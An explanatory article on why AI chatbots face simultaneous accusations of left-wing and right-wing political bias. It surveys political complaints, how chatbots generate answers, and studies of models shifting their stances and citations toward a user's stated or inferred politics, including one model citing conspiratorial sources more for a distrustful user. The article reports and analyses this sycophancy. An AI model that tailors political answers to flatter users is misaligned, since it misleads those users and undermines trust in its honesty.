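# Why one AI system is accused of left-wing and right-wing bias at the same time

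## The two complaints and how a chatbot comes to answer a political question

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions in ordinary language, including political ones. American conservatives have accused them of favoring the left since early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. Progressives object that the same products, or the companies behind them, serve the right. Both sides call this *bias*, meaning a systematic lean that the speaker considers unjustified. A *lean* (or slant) is the direction, left or right, in which an answer departs from a stated *reference point*, such as the midpoint between the parties, majority opinion or expert consensus. Critics often don't state their reference point. Most of the evidence in the dispute is American, so "left" and "right" are mostly used here as in US party politics.

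### The complaints

On December 1, 2026, four weeks after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama. *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported the speech as a warning that biased models threaten free speech. Vance said that, with "the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of powerful models are "extremely progressive in their politics", and that without accountability they will embed that worldview in every answer. *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (Webindia123, 2026), a fuller account, also reports his claim that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. That example concerns software rather than an answer about politics, and much of the rest of his argument is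 a prediction.

The charge was by then almost four years old. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) collected early cases, including ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" and its warm description of Joe Biden. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised at the time to make the *default* more neutral. The default is how a model answers when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for a particular viewpoint. In 2025 officeholders took up the charge. Stancy's *'Deregulatory flavor'* (2025) reported that Vance warned against "ideological bias" in American AI at a summit in Paris that February. The Spokesman-Review reported that House Republicans subpoenaed AI developers in March, and that in July Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an investigation and President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.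 Bailey objected that chatbots had ranked Trump low among presidents. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quoted his letters, which accused the companies' products of disregarding "objective historical facts".

Many of the circulating examples come from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors news organizations and technology companies. On election day, November 3, 2026, Ruiz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say 'No' to Photo ID* that MRC researchers had asked six chatbots whether people should have to show photo ID to vote, and only ChatGPT answered "No". Two months earlier, Lord's (2026) *AI, ChatGPT, And Its Anti-Trump Propaganda* described another MRC test, in which ChatGPT scored Trump nine out of ten as a threat to democracy. In April, the group's technology arm, MRC Free Speech America (2026),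 complained that ChatGPT blamed Republicans for the 2025 government shutdown and refused to find an embarrassing picture of Democrats at the State of the Union address. The photo ID test fits poorly with Vance's claim about virtually every powerful model, since five of the six chatbots did not give the answer the MRC objected to.

Four days after Vance's speech, the *New Republic*, a left-leaning magazine, published a reply titled *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026). Molloy noted that Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, is the one owner Vance excepted and also the one "who's been caught" pushing his politics into a chatbot. Molloy and Vance both assume that an owner can put a political view into a model's answers, but they disagree about which owners do it.

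Other Democrats and progressives fear the government more than the owners. Trump's order of July 23, 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias". On the same day Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Markey (2025) argued that the charge of left-wing bias is false, because Republicans mistake fact-based results for hostility to conservatives. He also argued that the order would be dangerous even if the charge were true, because companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would have a financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. A year later Ludwig (2026), in *Trump’s FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for “Woke AI”*, raised the same alarm about the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency.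 Markey's second argument predicts a rightward lean, and on the day of the order he could not yet cite a chatbot answer that showed the order's effect. His evidence was a post generated by Grok, according to which xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. This evidence is weak because a chatbot generates statements about its own training in the same way as any other text and can get them wrong.

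The largest protest from the left, QuitGPT, began in early February 2026 and asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traced the campaign to records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) called Brockman the committee's largest donor of 2025. The organizers later objected to OpenAI's contracts with federal agencies as well, and the campaign grew after the company's deal with the Pentagon.

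Nobody has a firm count of how many people took part in the boycott, and the published figures measure different acts, so they can't be read as a trend. The organizers first claimed 17,000 pledges. After the Pentagon deal they claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* shows that this total included people who had only shared news of the boycott. In June the pledge count was 700,000, and psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, put cancellations at over four million.

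### Answers, sources and companies

QuitGPT's main grievances have little to do with what ChatGPT writes. In *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, Caswell (2026) described concern about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. The organizers' follow-up campaign, Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman and others set up and that the organizers accuse of trying to destroy AI regulation. These objections would stand even if ChatGPT's answers moved sharply left, whereas the MRC's photo ID complaint is about a reply and would disappear if the reply changed. So a conservative who calls ChatGPT left-wing and a progressive who is boycotting it over Trump donations can both be right about the facts.

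Even when both sides criticize the company itself, they focus on different people in it. Fox News reported in May 2026 that media watchdogs had noted deep ties to the Democratic Party among top executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. At the time, QuitGPT was campaigning against OpenAI over its president's gifts to Trump's super PAC. A company can have both kinds of executive, and their political ties don't establish how its model answers.

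Complaints about sources fall between these. Fox News asked chatbots for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, shortly after publishing a story on crude posts from his old Reddit account. Gemini mentioned scrutiny of his online past but not the Fox story. ChatGPT described Republicans using the posts in attack ads and cited a local newspaper behind a paywall. Claude linked to an older Fox article and left out the new revelations. The objection is to what the chatbots left out and which outlets they cited, and it could hold even if every sentence in the three replies was accurate. Google replied that it designs Gemini to give neutral responses that favor no ideology or candidate.

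The MRC has also traced sources further back, to the agreements under which AI companies license articles. NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025) examined 97 agreements between five technology companies and media organizations, using political ratings from AllSides, which rates outlets from left to right. AllSides had rated 39 of the partners. The article counts 21 on the left, 14 in the center and two on the right, which adds up to 37 rather than 39. Its headline figure of 59 percent on the left would require 23 of the 39. The imbalance is large on either count. But 58 of the 97 have no rating, and a list of contracts does not show how much the licensed articles influence a model compared with everything else it learns from.

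Studies can blur the same distinctions. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90 percent of the chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The 90 percent is not a rate of political bias, because an answer with a wrong date and no political lean would count toward it.

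The public mixes these categories together. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party. This warning alone cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 23 percent. A stronger version, which cut the effect by 28 percent, added Altman's possible political ties and a photograph of him with Trump or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant would like less. Both warnings also made participants more likely to judge ChatGPT biased against their own party, although the model and its instructions were the same for everyone. Adding the ties and the photograph made little measurable difference.

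### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot's reply is the product of several steps, and a lean can enter at most of them without anyone intending it.

A chatbot is built on a model that first learns to predict text. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. What it learns about voter ID or abortion depends on who has written about them, how often and in what tone. At this stage, the model can continue either side's party manifesto in the same voice, but it has no settled way of answering a question.

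In the next stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings. People, or other models following written rules, compare possible replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. The raters' politics can affect the replies, and so can rules written without any party in mind. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told USA Today in 2023 that ChatGPT's training taught it to avoid heated political topics and to be careful with questions about marginalized groups. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, saw the result as a product that favored the left, though he and Riedl could have been describing the same replies.

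In the finished product, every conversation starts with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions to the model from its developer or a business deploying it. These instructions can turn a cautious model into an advocate. In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold, which meant arguing against rent control with some participants and against the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves with others. Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A screenshot of a rent control conversation would look right-wing and a screenshot of a tax cut conversation would look left-wing, though ChatGPT was following the same instruction in both.

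The conversation so far comes next, including anything users have revealed about themselves. A model may shift toward the views it infers a user holds. This is called *accommodation*, and it is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

When asked about current events, the product usually searches the web and adds the results to the model's input. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. The best chose the right option more than 90 percent of the time, on events only hours old that could not have appeared in any pretraining text. The search system's choice of pages can shape the answer to such questions as much as anything the model learned earlier, and that choice is the step to examine in the Platner case.

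Finally, the model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities or an adjusted version of them. Suppose a model opens its reply to a yes-or-no question with "No" seven times in ten. About three in ten users will then see a different opening from the same model on the same day. This randomness spreads answers around whatever lean the earlier steps produced, without adding a lean of its own.

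Everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same pretraining and ratings, and everyone who uses a given product usually gets the same system prompt. The conversation, the search results and the random draw are specific to a single exchange. Vance's theory that makers embed their worldview concerns the ratings and the system prompt, the parts a company controls most directly. But researchers told Michigan Public (2025) that a left-of-center answer often results from how someone framed the question or which part of the internet the system is summarizing. As of July 2025, they knew of no proof that anyone had deliberately designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers.

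### A distance model of the two complaints

A small model helps to keep the possible explanations apart. It is a device made up for this purpose, not a finding from the research literature. Put every answer on a line from left (negative numbers) to right (positive numbers). An answer sits at *x*. A critic has a reference point *r*, the place where a neutral answer would sit, and a tolerance *t*, the distance the critic will overlook. The critic complains when

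|*x* − *r*| > *t*

and calls the answer right-wing if *x* lies to the right of *r*, left-wing if it lies to the left.

Suppose an answer is at *x* = 0 and two critics each have *t* = 0.3. The progressive critic's reference point is −0.5 and the conservative's is +0.5. The answer is 0.5 away from both, which is more than 0.3, so the progressive calls it right-wing and the conservative calls the same answer left-wing.

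The developer also cannot fix this by moving the answer. The progressive accepts anything from −0.8 to −0.2 and the conservative anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so no answer satisfies both. Moving the answer to 0.25 satisfies the conservative but leaves the progressive 0.75 away instead of 0.5. In general, one answer can satisfy two critics with the same tolerance *t* only if their reference points are at most 2*t* apart. Here they are 1.0 apart and 2*t* is 0.6.

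Complaints from both sides show that a chatbot's answer lies between its critics' positions, but not that the answer is balanced. In the model, critics at 0.2 and 1.0, each with a tolerance of 0.3, would both complain about an answer at 0.6. The first would call it right-wing and the second would call it left-wing, although it is well to the right of zero.

The double complaint can also arise without differing reference points, when both critics agree that neutral means *r* = 0, still with *t* = 0.3. If the chatbot gives one of them an answer at −0.4 and the other an answer at +0.4, both will complain, and each will be right about the answer they received. The same can happen when a chatbot's answers vary but average zero, and each critic sees mainly the ones other people chose to share. Or the answer may be at zero for everyone, but the conservative reads it as −0.4 and the progressive as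 +0.4. Communication researchers call this the *hostile media effect*, the tendency of partisans on opposing sides to see the same coverage as biased against their own side.

So four things can vary: the answer itself, the selection of answers a critic sees, the reference point, and the method used to measure the answer's position. Measurement is a problem for researchers as well as partisans, because to estimate *x*, someone has to choose the questions, decide what counts as left or right, and score the replies. A real answer may also be left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another, which a single line cannot represent.

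## How the same model gives different political answers

Both complaints could be accurate. If a chatbot gives progressives one answer and conservatives another, each side may be correctly describing the answers it received. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question each time and changing only the information the model has about the person asking.

### One question, different askers

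In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political questions to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The questions came from three sources. The Political Compass Test is a quiz of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The Pew Political Typology, a quiz that sorts Americans into political groups, supplied 25 questions. The American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, supplied 1,540 questions with recorded answers from Democrats and Republicans. The experiment collected 30,990 responses.

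All six models leaned left on all three instruments when given no information about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 panel questions that divide the parties most, adding one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican". They didn't change the questions or the answer options.

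To place an answer, they compared it with the answers that supporters of each party had given, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the amount of movement along the answer scale that it takes to turn one set of answers into another. In the main experiment a model answered each question once, so the distance is simply an average. Number the *K* options in order. If the model picks option *m*, and a share *p*ₖ of a party's supporters picked option *k*, the distance is

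*D* = Σ *p*ₖ · |*k* − *m*| / (*K* − 1)

It runs from 0, when all the supporters picked the same option as the model, to 1, when the model is at one end of the scale and all the supporters are at the other.

In an invented example, a question has four options, from strong support (1) to strong opposition (4). Democrats split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, and Republicans 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. If the model picks option 2, it is on average 0.75 steps from Democrats and 1.2 steps from Republicans. Dividing by three gives distances of 0.25 and 0.40, so the answer counts as closer to Democrats. The table shows how often that happened on the 500 divisive questions, as a range across the six models.

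| Sentence before the question | Answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans |
|---|---|
| None (the default) | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, …" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, …" | 14–43% |

With the conservative sentence, all six models went from siding mostly with Democrats to siding mostly with Republicans. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), five of the six crossed from left to right, including GPT-5, which moved from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50 and stayed on the left. An opening sentence alone doesn't cause the shift. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, each model's share stayed within five points of its default.

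Choosing divisive questions makes the default lean look larger than it is across the whole panel, where the share closer to Democrats was 57–63 percent. That choice does not explain why the answers change from one asker to another, because every asker used the same 500 questions.

### Why the answers moved further to the right

The conservative sentence moved answers much further than the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the rightward shift as the drop in distance from Republicans, which averaged 0.081, and the leftward shift as the drop in distance from Democrats, which averaged 0.010, about an eighth as much. The imbalance is smaller when measured by the share of questions, which swung 28 to 62 percentage points to the right and 10 to 17 to the left.

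They explain the larger shift to the right as a ceiling effect. A model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left and a lot of room to move right. They point out that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and least far left for the progressive (−0.79). If training had taught models to resist conservative cues, the most left-leaning models should have moved least for the conservative.

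The arithmetic supports their argument. The share starts at 70–77 percent, so it can rise by at most 30 points but can fall by 70 or more. The progressive sentence moved it by between a third and three quarters of the available room, and the conservative sentence by between a third and nine tenths. The distance measure also has a ceiling. In the invented example, a model that switches from option 2 to option 1 has moved left, but its distance from Democrats is still 0.25.

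The ratio of eight should carry little weight, because a ratio to a number near zero is unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the models' mean distance from Democrats was the same with the progressive sentence as without it, while the rightward shift stayed as large as before. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. There are only six models, and each model's default score is used to calculate both its lean and its shift, which tends to produce a correlation by itself.

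Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model's default answers are partly an accommodation to the presumed asker. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model which option the person asking wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the Democratic-leaning option 75 percent of the time and the Republican-leaning one 11 percent. They named the Democratic-leaning option 87 percent of the time for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker in their own words, and 94 percent of 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. Most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. On this reading, the models infer a left-leaning audience when an audit question gives no identity, and they adjust their answers to suit it.

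That step is less secure than the main result. In the same descriptions, the asker wanted Democratic answers but was close to the political center, averaging 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A model might also name as "wanted" whatever option it is about to give. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports only as evidence of behavior, because they may not describe the computation behind an answer. Another of their checks also weakens the argument. When the asker was an "ordinary American", a civics student or a retiree, the distance from Democrats changed by at most 0.035. On the same 30 questions, it changed by 0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican. If the default lean were mostly deference to an imagined academic, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real.

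The model may also be treating the test sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request to answer in character. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this can't fully explain the results but concede that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes.

A later experiment found the opposite imbalance. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short user profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked questions adapted from national election surveys in the US, Britain and Australia. All eight models' answers moved toward the user's stated ideology, but six moved further for liberals than for conservatives. Compared with its answers for an ideologically neutral profile, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna moved 0.51 points on a five-point scale for a liberal and 0.17 for a conservative.

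The two experiments differ in their questions, scales, models and starting points, any of which could produce the reversal. OpenAI's finding that charged liberal prompts sway its models most seems to agree with the second experiment, but it concerns the slant of the prompt rather than the identity of the user. Both experiments found that models shift toward the side a user claims, but neither establishes which side gets the larger shift in general.

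### From stated identities to ordinary chats

People probably announce their party to a chatbot far less often than users do in these experiments. Revealing it in passing is more natural. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) scripted 7,500 conversations in which a user mentioned political views during small talk, then asked a question on the topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. The study tested six systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral (a French company) and DeepSeek.

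As a harmless comparison, some conversations were about pineapple on pizza. Every system moved toward the user's opinion there, so all of them are capable of accommodation. On abortion they diverged:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered most users and moved toward the views of each.
- Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and with almost nobody else, but did not move toward their views.
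- xAI's Grok 4.3 moved toward conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

On climate change and the moral status of Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same answer, and Grok made the most concessions to climate skeptics. How much an answer changes to suit the user therefore depends on both the product and the subject. A chat with one system about abortion isn't enough to conclude that "AI tells people what they want to hear", because that description fits GPT-5.5 well but Gemma 4 poorly.

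Timoneda also shows why an average score can hide these differences. Suppose 0 means that abortion should always be illegal and 10 that it should always be legal. An average of 5 could come from a system that refuses everyone (auditors usually score refusals at the midpoint), one that gives everyone a balanced answer, or one that gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1. Users can't tell that the third system's answers vary by user either, because each user sees only their own conversations.

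Scripted users reveal their politics when the script tells them to, so *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is useful because it studied real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask, making 90 queries on average. The researchers then had two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, once with the student's chat history and once without it. Each student rated how close the two explanations came to their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4.

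Having the history made no significant difference on average. It mattered only when the model could work out the student's politics from it. Explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when a model described the student's politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all. GPT-4.1 Mini gave an at least somewhat accurate description for 71 percent of the students and Claude for 45 percent. Both models declined to guess at politics far more often than at personality, and Jain and colleagues suspect this is because everyday queries reveal less about politics. The sample is small and made up of students, but it gives the best available indication of the size of the effect in ordinary use. The effect is far smaller than the reversal Törnberg and Schimmel produced with one explicit sentence.

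### Memory

Chatbots increasingly retain information between conversations, so a user who mentioned a political party months ago may not need to mention it again. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory to keep preferences, recurring tasks and facts that users ask it to remember. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that OpenAI does not state in its help pages how ChatGPT selects what to use from them.

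That second study tested the product itself. It gave ChatGPT political statements, such as a preference for gun rights over gun control, through the memory feature and custom instructions (standing preferences that a user can write). The answers then aligned with the politics that the statements implied, and the reasoning and vocabulary differed between the two sides.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured how one sentence about the user, stored in a model's memory, affects which sources the model cites. Six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the 2026 midterms. Each model could search, but the search always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and one that advanced a false or conspiratorial claim. Only the stored sentence changed. Over 3,000 trials, "The user identifies as a Republican"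 shifted the first three citations rightward, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. The Democratic version produced a smaller leftward shift that was not statistically significant. All six models' citations already leaned left without any stored sentence, so here too there may have been less room to shift further left. Storing that the user was a professor or a real estate broker, jobs that lean Democratic and Republican respectively in the US, made no significant difference.

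Answers shifted to the right in a similar way when a sentence said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that sentence, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent. The three OpenAI models did not cite those articles in any condition.

Hagar ran these models in a research setup, not in the consumer versions of ChatGPT or Claude, where the company decides what to remember about users and when to use it. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) avoids this limitation by having real users paste the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. ChatGPT users also share what the product has stored about them. Repeating this study with divisive political questions and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would directly measure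 how much answers differ between real accounts.

### Wording, language, chance and updates

Two people who reveal nothing about themselves can also get different answers if they phrase the question differently. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The answers moved toward the side associated with the term by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale. When the questions contained opposing premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow, the gap grew to 1.14 points. Part of that larger gap may reflect models agreeing with the premise rather than changing their view of the policy.

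Most of these shifts changed how strongly a model supported something, not which side it supported. Changing the term reversed the side in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed commercial models. In the commercial models' free-text answers, which most closely resemble normal use, the figure was 1.2 percent. That last figure depends on the *grader*, the person or model that scores the answers. With a different model as the only grader, it ranged from 0.6 to 11.3 percent.

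The effect of contested terms varied more by issue than by country. They shifted answers by 1.10 points on Gaza and 1.01 on gun control but only 0.28 on immigration, while the average effects in the US, Britain and Australia were nearly the same. A model's answers can therefore look stable or easily changed by wording, depending on which topic a critic picks.

The language of a prompt can affect a model's political answers more than its wording does. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them outside US politics, using five ways of prompting, including counterarguments and reversed questions. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok 3 mini changed its stance on five issues and the small model Mistral 7B on 19. Translating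 the prompt was the most effective way to change an answer, and in disputes between countries the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was in. Many of the prompts offered only two sides, a format that critics of forced-choice tests consider unrepresentative of real use. Language can also affect whether a chatbot answers at all. Timoneda cites an earlier audit in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English.

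Models choose tokens partly at random, but their political answers usually change little when a prompt is repeated. Törnberg and Schimmel ran their main questions four times, and in most cases a model picked the same option every time. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each prompt five times. The commercial models gave answers on both sides of the neutral midpoint for at most 4.3 percent of prompts, compared with 17 percent for the least stable open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. A screenshot that nobody else can reproduce may show a chance result, but when two users consistently get opposite answers from a commercial model, a difference in their prompts or histories is the more likely cause.

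The model behind a product also changes over time, sometimes without any change in its average political position. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok, whose instructions xAI has repeatedly edited. On abortion, Grok 3's answers shifted toward the views of both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3's did so only for conservatives. Liberal and conservative users would therefore disagree about whether the update had changed anything, and an audit of the average position would have missed the change.

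### Changes of stance and changes of emphasis

So far, "a different answer" has meant a change in either stance or emphasis. A model changes its *stance* when it supports a policy for one user and opposes it for another. It changes its *emphasis* when it reaches the same conclusion with different arguments, sources or vocabulary. Törnberg and Schimmel's multiple-choice questions can detect only changes in stance. Hagar's citation counts concern emphasis, since a model can cite a conservative newspaper first and still say that fraud is unlikely to decide the election.

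In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how a user's political identity and opinions affect a model's answers. They asked 13 models to comment on short, balanced news items. Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, graded each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and flagged specific faults, such as treating one position as the only defensible one or leaving out one side's facts.

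A group label alone shifted all 13 models' answers toward that group's presumed politics. Models that reacted more strongly to labels tended to react less strongly to stated opinions (a correlation of −0.76). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed the label closely but moved away from a stated opinion. A test that uses only one kind of cue can therefore make a model look steady even if the other kind would change its answers a lot.

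The group label also shifted the model's stance with fewer visible faults than the opinion did. The graders found that 18 percent of comments treated one side as the only defensible one when the prompt gave no information about the user, compared with 30 percent with a group label and 38 percent with an opinion. Comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9 percent to 20 percent with a label and 28 percent with an opinion. Because the label still more than doubled the rate of omissions, Fu and colleagues overstate the difference when they conclude that a response to identity alone looks balanced and is harder to detect. Their prompts also told the model that it was writing an analysis for this particular user, which may have encouraged some tailoring.

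Two screenshots in which a model gives opposite verdicts on the same policy are clear evidence of inconsistency. When the verdict is the same but the answers stress different facts, the model may be adapting its explanation to the reader, as a teacher might, or withholding what the reader would dislike. Telling these apart requires reading both answers in full and judging which facts mattered.

### What accommodation predicts about the complaints

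If chatbots adapt their answers to suit their users, people should mostly see answers they like in their own chats and answers they dislike in other people's screenshots. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which compared how users judge the answers they receive with how they judge the answers their opponents receive.

In the distance model from the previous section, no single answer could satisfy both the progressive critic, whose reference point was −0.5, and the conservative critic, whose reference point was +0.5. A chatbot that privately gives the progressive −0.4 and the conservative +0.3 stays within the tolerance of 0.3 for both. When they swap screenshots, the conservative sees an answer 0.9 away from their own reference point and calls the chatbot left-wing, while the progressive sees one 0.8 away from theirs and calls it right-wing.

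The default lean makes the prediction different for conservatives and progressives. A conservative who tests a chatbot from a new account, with no history and no stated politics, gets the default answer, which leaned left in every model Törnberg and Schimmel tested. That conservative can complain of left-wing bias from their own chat alone. A progressive who does the same gets an answer much closer to their own views, and would usually have to see a conservative's chat or use a differently tuned product to find a right-wing answer.

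Accommodation also can't explain every complaint. Most systems held firm on climate change, for example, so a skeptic would get an answer they dislike even in their own chat. Gemma 4 refused every user on abortion. If both sides still accuse it of opposite biases after getting the same refusal, the difference must come from something other than the answer.

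## How a few shared answers come to represent millions

Each person sees only a tiny part of what a chatbot writes. Most people see the answers behind a political controversy in other users' posts, after those users have filtered them several times.

### From a test to a post

The filtering begins with the choice of question, because people who suspect a chatbot of bias tend to ask whatever is most likely to reveal it. In February 2023 the Washington Examiner reported that conservatives were testing ChatGPT this way. Senator Ted Cruz posted a comparison in which ChatGPT declined to write positively about him but wrote positively about Fidel Castro. Chaya Raichik, who created the Libs of TikTok account, posted that ChatGPT had refused to praise Ben Shapiro, founder of the conservative Daily Wire, but had written a "glowing report" about the former CNN host Brian Stelter.

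Testers can also try again. Someone who gets a dull answer can rephrase the question, and people rarely post the dull ones. If a model gives a slanted reply to a certain kind of question with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2 percent, a user who tries 20 times has a 33 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 people each try 20 times, about 330 of them will have something to post. Their screenshots will be genuine, but nobody else will see the roughly 19,600 unremarkable replies.

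A screenshot often shows only one question and answer, leaving out the earlier conversation and any custom instructions, both of which can change an answer through accommodation. In Timoneda's scripted conversations about abortion, Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users in 4 percent of its first answers and 56 percent of its third, after the user had pressed it twice. The positions in those third answers averaged 9.18 on a scale where 10 means that abortion should always be legal. A screenshot of the last exchange would make Grok appear to volunteer strong support for abortion rights, although in most of these conversations it had taken no position until the user insisted. Cropping matters less for the newer Grok 4.3, which took a position with the same users in 34 percent of first answers and 30 percent of third answers.

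Finally, the audience filters the answers by choosing which ones to share. Conservatives have a reason to share an answer that flatters Democrats, and progressives have a reason to share one that flatters Trump, but neither group has much to say about a balanced answer.

### Three billion messages a day

Chatbots write so many answers that even a very small share of slanted ones gives these filters enough to work with. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. That August, Samaa TV reported that OpenAI said the daily total had passed three billion. The Jordanian news site Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (September 2026) also gives about three billion, citing the *New York Post*, but it may be repeating the older figure.

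The number is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI announced the three billion, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) refers to more than 1 billion people using it. OpenAI has also found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated, by the company's own definition, that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Take the rate as exactly 0.01 percent and assume one response per message:

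3,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 300,000 slanted answers a day

OpenAI did not say how many lean each way. Suppose that 240,000 lean left and 60,000 lean right. A progressive account that posted ten right-leaning answers a day would take more than 16 years to use up the examples from a single day. A conservative account posting left-leaning answers at the same rate would have four times as many to choose from, but would post no more of them. Followers of either account would see ten real examples a day, all leaning the same way, whether the ratio was four to one or the reverse, so they could not tell the ratio from the posts.

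Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower than OpenAI's estimate, there would still be 2,400 left-leaning and 600 right-leaning answers every day.

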